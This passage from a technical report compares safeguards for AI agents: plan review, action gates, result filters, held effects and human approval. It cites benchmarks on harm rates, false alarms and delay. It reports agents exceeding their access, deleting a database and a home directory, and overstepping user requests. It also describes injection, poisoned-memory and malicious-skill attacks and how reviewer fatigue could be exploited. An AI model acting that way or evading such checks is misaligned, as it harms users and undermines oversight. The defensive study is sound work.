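A delay helps only if somebody notices the problem before the delay ends. Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes of discovering the deletion. But PocketOS lost its database on a Friday afternoon, so a 48-hour delay would have expired on Sunday, too soon if nobody had looked until Monday. Other failures take far longer to find. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems, and that one of the incidents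 went undetected for months.

Letting an agent repair its own mistake can make things worse. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* reports that in August 2026 an agent trying to undo an error mistook a developer's home directory for a temporary backup and deleted it. Abdelwahab observes that a person who realizes they have made a mistake tends to stop and ask for help, while an agent tends to keep going. Sudhakavya Bodapati Venkata, an engineer quoted by TechTarget, makes a similar point about agents that try to restore a failing service. A repair can itself destroy data, so it needs a check before it runs, preferably by somebody other than the agent that made the mistake.

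## How do the stages compare on harm stopped, false alarms and delay?

Most experiments on these checks differ in their agents, tasks and attacks, so one check may score better than another because of when it acts, how it works or how hard its test was. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) remove some of this uncertainty in *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* by attaching different guards to the same agent, which controls a simulated household robot.

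### Six guards on one robot

The agent receives an instruction and writes a complete list of actions before the robot moves. Wang and colleagues ran the tests with two planning models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.2, which both now have successors. They used 300 safe instructions and 300 harmful ones, covering risks such as fire, electric shock and poisoning, and applied five attacks to the harmful ones. A run counted as harmful only if the robot caused the harm in the simulator.

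The guards worked at three stages. Some read the instruction before the agent planned anything, earlier than any of the five checks in the refund example. Others reviewed the plan or served as action gates.

Llama Guard 3 Vision and EMBGuard are trained classifiers that researchers tested on both instructions and plans. MADRA has several language-model agents debate the instruction. RoboGuard uses a language model to turn safety rules into logical formulas for the scene, then requests a new plan if the original plan breaks those rules. AgentSpec applies fixed rules to each action, while RoboSafe uses a language model to reason about each one.

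The table shows how often harm occurred in the attacked tasks, with the text-only versions of the two classifiers. The last column gives the share of safe tasks that each guard wrongly stopped with DeepSeek-V3.2.

| Guard | What it checks | Harm, GPT-4o | Harm, DeepSeek-V3.2 | False alarms, DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 47.7% | 41.9% | None |
| Llama Guard | Instruction | 20.1% | 17.7% | 2.7% |
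| Llama Guard | Plan | 21.2% | 20.2% | 18.4% |
| EMBGuard | Instruction | 19.7% | 17.5% | 18.1% |
| EMBGuard | Plan | 19.6% | 18.2% | 26.8% |
| MADRA | Instruction | 13.4% | 24.6% | 5.7% |
| RoboGuard | Plan | 23.9% | 23.7% | 3.3% |
| AgentSpec | Each action | 35.6% | 31.6% | 3.7% |
| RoboSafe | Each action | 5.8% | 15.1% | 74.9% |

### The same classifier at two stages

The two classifiers give the cleanest comparison, because only the stage changed. With GPT-4o, each prevented about as much harm when it checked the instruction as when it checked the plan. The differences were about one percentage point or less and could easily be chance.

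But reading the plan caused more false alarms. Llama Guard wrongly stopped 2.7% of safe tasks when it read the instruction and 18% to 22% when it read the plan, depending on the planning model. Wang and colleagues suggest that individual actions can look riskier out of context. For example, a list of actions that includes turning on a burner might seem harmful even if the request was to make soup.

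Plan review was more consistent across the five attacks, an advantage that the averages don't show. With GPT-4o and Llama Guard, harm ranged from 10% to 33% when the guard checked instructions, but only from 15% to 24% when it checked plans. EMBGuard's range was 6% to 35% on instructions and 14% to 23% on plans. This may be because attackers can reword a request more freely than they can change the actions needed to carry it out. An operator who worries most about the worst attack might accept more false alarms in exchange for that consistency.

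### A low harm rate can mislead

RoboSafe had the lowest harm rate with both models, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the fact that it checks every action just before it runs. But with GPT-4o it also stopped 91.0% of the safe tasks. The robot completed 11.3% of the safe tasks, compared with 64.8% without a guard.

RoboSafe intervened in 92.8% of attacked tasks and 91.0% of safe ones. When Llama Guard read instructions, it intervened in 60.0% of attacked tasks and 2.7% of safe ones. RoboSafe therefore prevented harm mainly by stopping nearly everything, so its score is poor evidence that action gates are more accurate.

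By contrast, AgentSpec, the other action gate, stopped only 3.4% of safe tasks with GPT-4o and barely reduced the number the robot completed. But harm still occurred in 35.6% of the attacked tasks.

With GPT-4o, the harm rate fell by 24 percentage points when RoboGuard was used, but the benchmark records RoboGuard as intervening in only 18% of attacked tasks. Blocking alone could therefore have lowered the rate by at most 18 points. Wang and colleagues attribute the low harm rate to replanning, so the benchmark probably doesn't count a rejected plan as an intervention if the agent then writes an acceptable one. If so, RoboGuard's 3.3% false alarm rate may also leave out safe plans that the agent had to rewrite.

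### What the benchmark can't separate

Apart from the two classifiers, each guard appears at only one stage, so we can't tell whether RoboSafe and AgentSpec differ from the plan reviewers because they check actions or because they use different methods. The results for RoboSafe and AgentSpec also differ so much from each other that knowing a guard is an action gate doesn't help predict how it will perform.

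The guard's input also affected the harm rate more than the stage at which it ran. With GPT-4o, giving Llama Guard the robot's camera image along with the plan raised the harm rate from 21.2% to 34.1%. Having the text-only version check plans instead of instructions changed the rate by only one percentage point.

The design also favors early checks. The harm is stated in the instructions, so a guard can often detect it without seeing a plan. Checking the request alone wouldn't work for the hotel refund, where the customer's request is honest and the problem is in the cancellation terms. The agent also lists all its actions in advance, so an action gate has little information that a plan reviewer lacks, apart from the current state of the room.

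Every guard in the benchmark checks actions before they run. Its action gates are "post-hoc" only in the sense that they check an action after the agent proposes it. The results therefore don't measure how well result filters, reply filters or trajectory audits work.

### How much delay does each stage add?

We can compare the delays from a plan review and an action gate with two formulas:

plan review delay = p + r(w + p)

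action gate delay = n × g

Here p is the time to review a plan, r is the number of times the reviewer sends it back, and w is the time the agent takes to write another. For the gate, n is the number of actions and g is the time to check one.

Suppose a plan review takes 3 seconds and each action check takes 0.4 seconds. Action checks add 2.8 seconds to a seven-action task and 3.2 seconds to an eight-action task, so plan review is quicker for tasks with eight or more actions. But if the reviewer rejects the first plan, the agent spends 5 seconds writing another, and the second plan passes review, the total delay is 11 seconds, and plan review is quicker only for tasks with 28 or more actions.

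| Actions in the task | Action gate | Plan review, first plan approved | Plan review, one rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.6 s | 3 s | 11 s |
| 8 | 3.2 s | 3 s | 11 s |
| 20 | 8.0 s | 3 s | 11 s |
| 30 | 12.0 s | 3 s | 11 s |

The gate's formula leaves out rework. When a gate blocks a call, the agent has to propose another, which the gate must also check. *Safety Sentry* (2026) presents a guard that can allow an action, refuse it or ask the user. In one of the paper's tests, an agent running on GPT-5.5 took 3.75 seconds per step. At that speed, each blocked call would add about 4.2 seconds, as much as ten ordinary checks. If a gate wrongly blocked one call in ten, the delay it adds would roughly double.

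*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested repeated checking and revision in simulated airline and retail customer service. Dantas and colleagues cited this study for its low rate of safe completions. A verifier read each proposed action and could send it back, with up to three attempts per turn. Agents with this system used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens as those without it, and they recovered from a block in at most about 21% of cases.

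The system also called a separate planner on every turn, so checking doesn't account for all the extra tokens. The two models were small, and stronger ones might recover more often. But replanning can be expensive with strong models too, as Soteria's cost per airline task with Claude Opus 4.6 shows.

### Why the method matters more than the stage

Wang and colleagues also timed the guards alone, without the agent or the simulator. The table gives the average time per safe task with GPT-4o.

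| Stage | Quickest guard | Slowest guard |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | A trained classifier: under 1 s | MADRA: 9.72 s |
| Plan | A trained classifier: under 1 s | RoboGuard: 7.59 s |
| Each action | AgentSpec: 0.00 s | RoboSafe: 22.81 s |

The quickest and slowest guards were both action gates. AgentSpec, the quickest, compares text and object states with fixed rules, which takes almost no time no matter how often it runs. RoboSafe, the slowest, calls a language model for every action, so its total delay grows with the length of the task.

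RoboSafe made safe tasks take 4.45 times as long with GPT-4o and 20.4 times as long with DeepSeek-V3.2. These ratios understate the delay, because RoboSafe wrongly stopped many of the tasks early.

The gap between methods can be much larger than this. In *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (2026), a language model took an average of 15.3 seconds per check, while a program that tests formal rules took 0.44 milliseconds. The language model may still be worth the wait when a decision depends on what the user meant.

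Small trained guards fall between these extremes. *StepGuard* reports 0.6 seconds per check and an average of 4.22 tool calls per AgentDojo task, so the checks took 2.53 seconds per task, about 7% of the running time. On tasks that short, a three-second plan review would have taken slightly longer than the checks.

Some of the difference in delay between guards comes from how much text they produce. The guard in *Safety Sentry* took 1.57 seconds per step and produced about 78 tokens, including a reason and sometimes a question for the user. Llama Guard 3 took 0.15 seconds on the same hardware but produced only a verdict of safe or unsafe. The slower guard could still save time if its explanation lets a person decide without rereading the whole record.

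The stage did affect how soon the robot's guards ended a harmful task. When Llama Guard blocked an instruction, the task took 2% to 6% as long as it would have without a guard. When it blocked a plan, the task took 30% to 88% as long, because the agent had already spent time planning. With AgentSpec, the task took 51% to 115% as long, because the robot had usually carried out some of its actions before AgentSpec stopped it.

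### Checking fewer actions

Developers can also reduce a gate's delay by using it on fewer actions. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a reviewer for Codex that runs only when the agent asks to do something its sandbox doesn't allow, such as editing files outside the permitted folders. If too many harmless requests reach the reviewer, OpenAI recommends adjusting the sandbox's boundary before loosening the reviewer's standards.

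Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a similar gate, which doesn't check tools that can't change anything or edits to files inside the user's project. For most other actions, a classifier first answers "block" or "allow" in a single token. It reasons at length and decides again only if its first answer is "block".

The average time for a check is then g₁ + f × g₂, where g₁ is the time for the quick answer, g₂ is the time for the reasoning, and f is the share of actions that need the reasoning. Anthropic's quick check flagged 8.5% of 10,000 real tool calls. At that rate, if the quick answer takes 0.2 seconds and the reasoning takes 3, the average check would take about 0.46 seconds instead of 3.

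The reasoning step also reduced false alarms on those calls from 8.5% to 0.4%. But it can only cancel alarms, so it can't catch anything the quick check missed. In a test on 52 real cases where an agent had overstepped what the user wanted, adding the step raised the share of dangerous actions that got through from 6.6% to 17%. That sample is small, but misses also rose from 1.8% to 5.7% on 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

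Anthropic considers the gate a substantial improvement for people who would otherwise turn off approvals, but not a replacement for careful human review of high-stakes systems. That seems right, since a 17% miss rate is high when an action can't be undone.

### Blocking and parallel checks

A blocking check makes the agent wait for a verdict, while a parallel check runs as the agent works. If the check takes c seconds and the work takes a seconds, a harmless task takes c + a seconds with a blocking check and the larger of c and a with a parallel one. With a two-second check and five seconds of work, that is seven seconds compared with five.

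According to OpenAI's *Guardrails* documentation for agent developers, checks on the user's request run in parallel with the agent by default. The agent may therefore have used tokens or run tools before a check raises an alarm. A blocking check prevents this by finishing before the agent starts.

Suppose the check takes two seconds and the booking agent makes its first tool call after 1.5 seconds. If that call looks up a booking, letting it run does little harm. If it cancels the booking, the verdict arrives half a second too late to stop it. A parallel check on the request can therefore be "post-hoc" in the stronger sense for the agent's first few actions, even though it started before any of them.

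A blocking check makes the whole task depend on the reviewer responding, so the software needs a rule for when the reviewer doesn't. For cybersecurity work, OpenAI recommends refusing the action if the review times out or becomes unavailable. This is safer than letting the action through, but a slow reviewer can then stop legitimate work without judging it harmful.

NVIDIA's *Speculative Generation* describes how one model can start writing an answer while another checks the user's request. The software holds back the answer until the check finishes, and discards it if the check finds the request unsafe.

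In NVIDIA's example, the system checks each request while it generates the answer. 2% of requests are unsafe, and the system wastes the tokens it uses to answer them. For the other 98%, the check adds no delay if it finishes before the answer does.

This works because an unsent answer affects no one. A tool call can have an effect as soon as it runs, so an agent's software would also have to hold back the effects of its calls.

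### Letting the agent continue while its effects wait

Hempel, Loose and colleagues (2026) built *Kairos*, a system that does this for coding agents. The agent works inside a virtual machine, and Kairos checks every file change and network request that would leave it. Tool calls and scripts go through the same check, so an agent can't avoid it by writing a script.

A written policy settles most cases immediately. It releases an effect if the values that control the effect, such as a recipient or a web address, come from trusted sources and the destination is allowed to receive the data. If the policy doesn't settle a case, Kairos holds the effect in one of three ways.

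| Effect | What happens before the verdict |
|---|---|
| A file change | Kairos applies it to a copy that only the agent can see |
| A request that changes something elsewhere | Kairos holds it and gives the agent a stand-in reply |
| A request that fetches information | The agent waits, because it needs the real answer |

A language model or a person later decides whether to release what Kairos has held. The delay can improve this decision because the reviewer sees what the agent did next. In Hempel and colleagues' example, an outside guide leads an agent to install a small script that runs whenever it saves its work to the project's history. Many projects use such scripts, so the installation alone proves little. When the agent saves its work, the script tries to send out a private key. The policy blocks that request, and the reviewer, who now has clear evidence, discards the script.

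On AgentDojo, with an agent running on GPT-4.1, Kairos reduced attack success from 47.0% to 2.7%. The agent completed 85.1% of harmless tasks, compared with 82.7% without a defense. In a variant where Kairos refused everything the policy left undecided, attack success hardly changed but utility fell to 42.7%.

Holding effects and reviewing them later therefore preserved about half of the agent's useful work. But the stricter version had no reviewer, so the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of reviewing later from the benefit of having a reviewer. A reviewer that made the agent wait for each verdict might have preserved much of the same work, though more slowly.

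The added overhead was modest. The policy released 83% of effects in harmless tasks without calling a model, and token use rose by 17.7% in those tasks and 33.6% under attack. In separate timing tests, Kairos added about 1.9 milliseconds per file operation and 1.2 milliseconds per network request, excluding the time for the reviewer's decisions. The results support holding effects as a way to keep an agent both safe and useful, but Hempel and colleagues didn't measure how much waiting the agent avoided by continuing.

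Stand-in replies cause problems when later steps depend on the real replies. On AgentDyn's open-ended tasks, an agent with Kairos completed 37.1% of users' tasks under attack, compared with 55.5% for an undefended agent. Tasks that continued past one held effect kept 90% of their utility, while those that continued past two or more kept 62%. The current version of Kairos also can't keep separate groups of held effects, so a new effect that needs holding forces a decision on the earlier ones.

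*Cordon* (2026) describes a similar system for tool calls. The system applies local changes to a copy, holds outgoing messages in an outbox, and checks them together before any take effect. In one test, an agent ran a cleanup command in a folder where it had permission to delete files. The system detected that the command would delete more files than the policy allowed and discarded the deletions.

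Cordon stopped the harm in all 45 risky workflows in its main test. Versions of existing defenses stopped 14, missed 26, and detected the other five only after the harm was done. The developers built these workflows around risks that emerge over several steps, the kind Cordon's rules address, so Cordon may do worse on other risks.

Holding effects also adds some delay. Cordon copies most of the working folder before it runs a command, so commands take longer to start in large projects. People outside the system have to wait for anything held in the outbox. For example, if the booking agent's refund is on hold, the agent can draft its reply to the customer, but the software shouldn't send it until the refund has gone through.

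## How should plan review and output filtering be combined?

Most agents that can change anything need both plan review and output filtering. In the refund example, the plan shows the order of the steps, but the amount appears only when the agent fills in the call. Every extra check adds delay and false alarms, so developers need a way to decide which risks justify one.

### A procedure for choosing checks

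1. List the agent's tools, including everything its credentials allow. PocketOS thought its token only managed web domains, and the agent used it to delete a database.
2. Mark what each tool can change and whether anybody can undo the change. Also mark any tool that can reveal private information or bring in text that outsiders wrote.
3. Ask whether the agent can know its steps in advance. If so, a person, a model or a program can review the whole sequence. If each result determines the next step, a plan can settle only the goal and its limits.
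4. For each risk, find the earliest point at which a checker could recognize the harm and the last point at which it could still prevent it. Put the check between those points.

Sometimes harm can be recognized only after it is done, as when a script does all its damage in one call. In such cases, the developer has to remove the tool, restrict it, or make its effects reversible.

*Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) similarly recommends that developers of agents that operate a computer explicitly assign some form of oversight to each of four kinds of action: payments, deletions, permission changes and outside messages. These don't all need the same oversight.

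A check covers only the actions routed through it, as Toyoda, Leung and U point out in *guardscope* (2026). In OpenAI's software for building agents, for example, checks on the user's request run only for the first agent in a chain, and reply filters run only for the agent that writes the final answer. OpenAI therefore recommends putting a check next to the tool that performs the action.

### Two worked examples

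The travel-booking agent can usually list its steps in advance, so each of the five checks has something to do.

| Risk | When a checker could recognize it | Last chance to prevent it | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent cancels before reading the terms | In the plan | Before the cancellation | Plan review |
| The terms contain planted instructions | When the tool returns the terms | Before the agent reads them | Result filter |
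| The refund has the wrong amount or card | When the agent fills in the call | Before the refund | Action gate |
| The reply includes another customer's details | In the draft reply | Before the customer receives it | Reply filter |
| Refunds are slightly too generous | Over many bookings | Before the next batch of refunds | Trajectory audit |

A program can review the plan here because the rule about order is exact. The gate can also be ordinary code that checks the card against the one used to pay for the booking, checks the amount against the hotel's terms, and requires a person's approval for anything above €200. If the payment service fails and the agent writes a new plan, the program has to review that plan too.

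A coding agent can't list its edits before it has seen which tests fail, but its user can still approve a plan that sets the scope, such as which parts of the project it may change and which systems it must leave alone. The other checks depend on the tool.

| Tool | What it can change | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Read project files | Nothing, but the files may contain planted instructions | Result filter |
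| Edit project files | Files that version control can restore | Tests and a review of the changes afterwards |
| Fetch web pages | Usually nothing, but the address can leak a secret | Action gate on the address, result filter on the page |
| Run shell commands | Anything the agent's credentials reach | Action gate, inside a sandbox |
| Deploy code or alter a live database | Systems that other people depend on | Action gate and human approval |

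Claude Code's auto mode, the gate that skips read-only tools and edits inside the project, divides the work similarly. A separate probe scans tool results and adds a warning if they look like an attempt to hijack the agent. The gate reads only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removed the agent's explanations so that the agent couldn't persuade the gate to make a bad decision, and removed tool results so that planted instructions couldn't reach it. The drawback is that the gate can't determine whether an agent trying to cancel job "abc123" looked up that name or invented it.

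### How much does a second check add?

Suppose a plan review misses 30% of harms and an action gate misses 20%. If their errors are independent, 0.3 × 0.2 = 6% of harms get past both. If the review also misses every harm the gate misses, 20% get past both, so the review prevents nothing that the gate wouldn't have stopped.

Most real pairs probably fall somewhere between. If m₁ and m₂ are the two miss rates and φ is the correlation between the misses, the share that gets past both checks is

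m₁m₂ + φ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂)).

In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) measured this correlation for action gates, which are "post-hoc" only in the sense that they check an action after the model proposes it. The test used 1,119 labelled actions, 560 of which a gate should have blocked. One gate was a set of 174 text-matching rules, and the others were language-model judges. The table applies Yang's median correlations to the plan review and gate above.

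| How the misses overlap | φ | Harms that get past both |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0 | 6.0% |
| Like the rules and a model judge | 0.014 | 6.3% |
| Like two model judges | 0.43 | 13.9% |
| Every harm the gate misses also escapes the review | 0.76 | 20.0% |

In Yang's data, the rules missed 13.4% of dangerous actions and one judge missed 10.5%, but together they missed only 1.3%. Two judges that each missed 10.5% still missed 5.2% when combined, almost five times the rate expected if their errors were independent. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites a similar result for combinations of different models, where reliability improved by less than half as much as it would have with independent errors.

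A check's accuracy on its own is a poor guide to how much it adds to other checks. When Yang added rules for cloud services, the rule set's miss rate fell by a fifth, but the new rules caught nothing that any group of three judges had missed.

Checks can also miss the same harms without sharing a flaw, because some harms are hard to recognize. Suppose 20 of 100 harms are hard to recognize and the other 80 are easy. The review misses 18 hard ones and 12 easy ones, while the gate misses 16 hard ones and 4 easy ones. Their overall miss rates are still 30% and 20%. Even if their errors are independent within each group, about 15 harms get past both.

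Yang tested no plan reviewers, so we don't know how correlated a plan reviewer's errors are with a gate's. They read different material, which should make the correlation lower. If the plan reviewer is a language model, a fixed-rule gate might add more than a second model would, at least for harms that can be covered by rules. Yang's rule set missed 52.9% of the dangerous actions in cases from areas its rules didn't target. None of the tests included an attacker who had studied the checks.

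Adding a check also increases false alarms. With a false alarm rate of 5% per plan and 3% per action, the share of harmless ten-action tasks that the checks interrupt at least once is

1 − 0.95 × 0.97¹⁰ ≈ 30%,

if the errors are independent. The gate alone would interrupt about 26%. If only two of the ten actions change anything and the gate checks only those, the combined figure falls to about 11%. Marking what each tool can change thus does more to reduce interruptions than dropping the plan review would.

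### S³: a check for each stage

S³, the system that Xiao and colleagues tested on mixed household errands, checks the user's request, the agent's memory, its plan, its choice of tool, the execution of the tool, and the result. A separate guard agent runs these six checks, so the supervised agent can't decide when to skip one.

The table shows attack success rates with no guard, one check at a time, and the complete system. Xiao and colleagues' tool-choice check is an action gate.

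| Risk | No guard | Plan review | Action gate | Result filter | Complete S³ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injection in the user's request | 100% | 8.9% | 2.2% | 100% | 0% |
| Poisoned memory | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Planted trigger that corrupts the plan | 100% | 3.0% | 0.7% | 100% | 0% |
| Disrupted choice of tool | 57.8% | 51.1% | 2.2% | 77.8% | 0% |
| Action that departs from a harmless plan | 95.6% | 91.1% | 97.8% | 95.6% | 0% |
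| Injection in a tool's result | 54.8% | 25.2% | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |

Plan review worked well on problems that had already shaped the plan. Of the three kinds of problem that arose later, it cut injections in a tool's result by more than half but barely affected the other two. The gate stopped nearly everything except departures from a harmless plan. Judged by attack success alone, adding a result filter to the gate would seem to help very little.

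The filter helps agents finish users' tasks. When a tool's result contained an injection, agents with only the gate safely completed 79.3% of tasks, while agents with only the result filter safely completed all of them. The filter removed the injection before the agent read it, whereas the gate blocked the harmful action when some agents had already abandoned the user's task.

The 0% result for departures from a harmless plan should be interpreted more cautiously. Only the check on execution helped there, and it is "post-hoc" in the stronger sense because it acts after the harm. If water meant for a plant lands on an appliance, the guard turns the appliance off and removes the water. The benchmark then counts the attack as unsuccessful, although a real television might still be ruined.

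Xiao and colleagues also tested S³ with parts removed. Without the recovery module, which repairs damage or returns the agent to its task, the system only blocked what it detected and so completed few or none of the harmless errands. With the module, it safely completed at least 97.8% of tasks in every category. Removing the simple rules that decide which checks to run left attack success at 0% but raised the guard's workload from 10–16 calls per task to 25–37.

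Xiao and colleagues tested the checks one at a time and all together, but never left out just one, so we can't tell whether the plan review prevented anything the other five checks would have missed. They also acknowledge that the rules behind the plan review and action gate closely matched the benchmark's risks, so those checks may do worse elsewhere.

### ClawSentry: cheap checks first

*ClawSentry* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for coding agents that load skills written by strangers. Before an agent first uses a skill, the system reviews the whole package, including any scripts. It uses fixed rules to look for suspicious features and a language model, which can read the files but not run them, to investigate unclear cases. This review happens before the agent's plan is reviewed and can keep a malicious skill from influencing the plan.

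After that, every proposed action goes through an action gate with up to three tiers:

| Tier | What it does | Share of 8,310 events that reached it |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Applies fixed rules and a risk score, without calling a model | 100% |
| L2 | Combines 25 attack patterns with one judgment from a language model | 12.5% |
| L3 | Has a model investigate the files and session history over several turns, with read-only tools | 1.4% |

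L2 can raise the risk L1 assigned, but needs separate, validated evidence to lower it and can't override L1's firmest findings. L3 can't run commands or write files, so an attacker who fools it can corrupt its judgment but can't use it to cause damage directly.

ClawSentry also keeps a record of the actions it has blocked. If it blocks a shell command to delete a credentials file and the agent then tries a Python script, the system compares the effects of the two actions. A gate that judged each call separately could miss the connection.

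The last check examines what a tool returned after an action has run. It looks for leaked secrets and hidden instructions but only reports them because, according to Wang and colleagues, the action has already taken effect and the common coding-agent frameworks offer no way to withdraw or rewrite a tool's result. The report can still prompt an operator to stop the session or, if the analysis finishes in time, make the gate stricter about the next action. Anthropic's probe can do slightly more because it runs on the company's own servers and adds its warning before the agent reads the result.

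On a benchmark of 155 cases with malicious skills, ClawSentry reduced the attack success rate from 33.5–49.7%, depending on the agent, to 9.1–15.0%. Completion of users' tasks also fell by 5 to 14.7 percentage points. With harmless skills, agents completed 98.7% of ordinary tasks, compared with 100% without ClawSentry.

To find out where the loss came from, Wang and colleagues tested the agent on 60 tasks under four conditions. It completed 50% of them with a harmless skill, 43.3% with no skill, 31.7% with a malicious skill and no guard, and 25% with the malicious skill and ClawSentry. Most of the loss therefore came from the malicious skill, and no later check could have recovered it.

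Their ablation suggests that early review and memory both help.

| Version | Attack success | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 12.7% | 25.5% |
| Without the package review | 23.7% | 30.5% |
| Without the memory of blocked actions | 19.3% | 29.8% |

These percentages correspond to 7 successful attacks in 55 cases, 14 in 59 and 11 in 57, so chance could explain much of the difference. The ablation also left the three tiers and the check after the action in place, so it doesn't show what each of those contributed.

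ClawSentry can also hold an action for a person to decide. The tests included no human reviewer, so every held action was counted as blocked. A reviewer might have approved some actions needed for legitimate tasks, but also some attacks.

### How reliable is a person as the last check?

Automatic checks often refer doubtful cases to a person, which prevents harm only if the person reads the referral and rejects the action. How developers count these referrals can change a study's results. One of Yang's judges referred 47 of the 560 dangerous actions to a human reviewer, and five of the study's conclusions reversed depending on whether such referrals counted as caught or missed.

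Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of prompts about single actions. Careful reviewers would also approve nearly all of them if nearly all the actions were harmless, so the figure doesn't prove that users are careless.

A controlled experiment in the same report is stronger evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands when they appeared early in a session and about 5% when they appeared after 50 or more prompts.

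The counts also show that the testers would have added little to the automatic gate. The gate let through 116 of the commands, and testers refused 6 of those. The gate and testers together would have missed 10.4%, compared with 11.0% for the gate alone.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in this result, and the testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful. The drop over a session is harder to explain by low stakes, since the testers had nothing at stake early on either. Anthropic made auto mode the default on several plans in August 2026, and by November it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

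Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, uses a simulation to show why asking more often could make an agent less safe. After ℓ reviews, the simulated reviewer catches a dangerous action with probability

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C)),

where C is the number of reviews they can do before tiring. With C = 25, the reviewer catches everything at first, 60% after 45 reviews and 20% from 65 onwards. When the guard sent this reviewer all 125 test actions, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. When it sent only the riskiest 64%, 42% did.

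Both rates are very poor, partly because Turan chose difficult actions. The simulation also assumes that people tire in this way, so it can't prove that they do. But it shows how an attacker could exploit fatigue by hiding one bad action among dozens of harmless ones. With a guard that referred most routine actions, 50 harmless actions gave the attack a 40% chance of success.

Showing people fewer prompts doesn't automatically make them more careful. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated agent through a day of email and travel. Seven of the agent's 18 actions, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond what the user had asked for.

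One group reviewed each action individually. Another first set rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. The rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but the group with rules approved 67% of the unrequested actions they saw, compared with 40% in the other group.

The comparison is imperfect because a "never" rule removed some actions before anybody saw them. Some approvals may also have been sensible, since a user can welcome an offer they didn't request. Still, participants chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so most rules only postponed the decision. For private information, "never" would have blocked both unrequested actions without stopping anything the task required, yet only 10 of 35 people chose it.

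### One plan approval or many action approvals?

If a coding agent makes 60 tool calls, a user who approves each one has to make 60 decisions. By that stage, the testers in Anthropic's experiment were refusing only about one dangerous command in 20. Approving the plan instead takes one decision, which the user makes before tiring of prompts.

Users seem to examine plans more closely than single actions. Anthropic reports that they reject 39% of Claude's plans, compared with 3% of single actions. But many of those rejections may be about the approach rather than safety, and participants in a study by He and colleagues often trusted flawed plans. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) also points out that approving a high-level plan can't catch a wrong argument in a later tool call.

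*Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four forms of supervision with 48 participants. Agents took fewer problematic actions under the plan-based strategies, but users weren't correspondingly better at intervening when such an action occurred. Approving a plan may therefore help prevent problems without preparing users to handle those that still occur.

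Asking the user for confirmation during the work can also help, because errors are usually easier to correct before the agent has built on them. In *When Should Users Check?* (2025), another experiment with 48 people, confirmations at intermediate points reduced task time by 13.5% compared with a single confirmation at the end, and 81% of participants preferred them.

Irreversible actions are the best candidates for those extra approvals, and they may be rare. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimates that only 0.8% of tool calls through the company's public interface appear irreversible. The figure is rough because Claude classified each call on its own and Anthropic couldn't see everything its customers' systems did. At that rate, an agent that made 500 calls a day would need about four approvals a day, few enough for someone to read each request properly.

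Experienced users already seem to be moving away from approving each action. The same study found that new users let Claude Code run without manual approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Watching and interrupting can work when harm develops slowly, but it wouldn't have saved a database that was deleted in nine seconds.

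The content of a prompt matters as well as its timing. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) draws on how software practitioners make these decisions, and recommends making an action's consequences and reversibility clear and letting users reject a whole approach as well as a single action. For the refund, the prompt could read "Send €180 to a card that did not pay for this booking; the bank may not return it". If the prompt showed only the payment tool's name and a booking number, the reviewer would have to work out the consequences.
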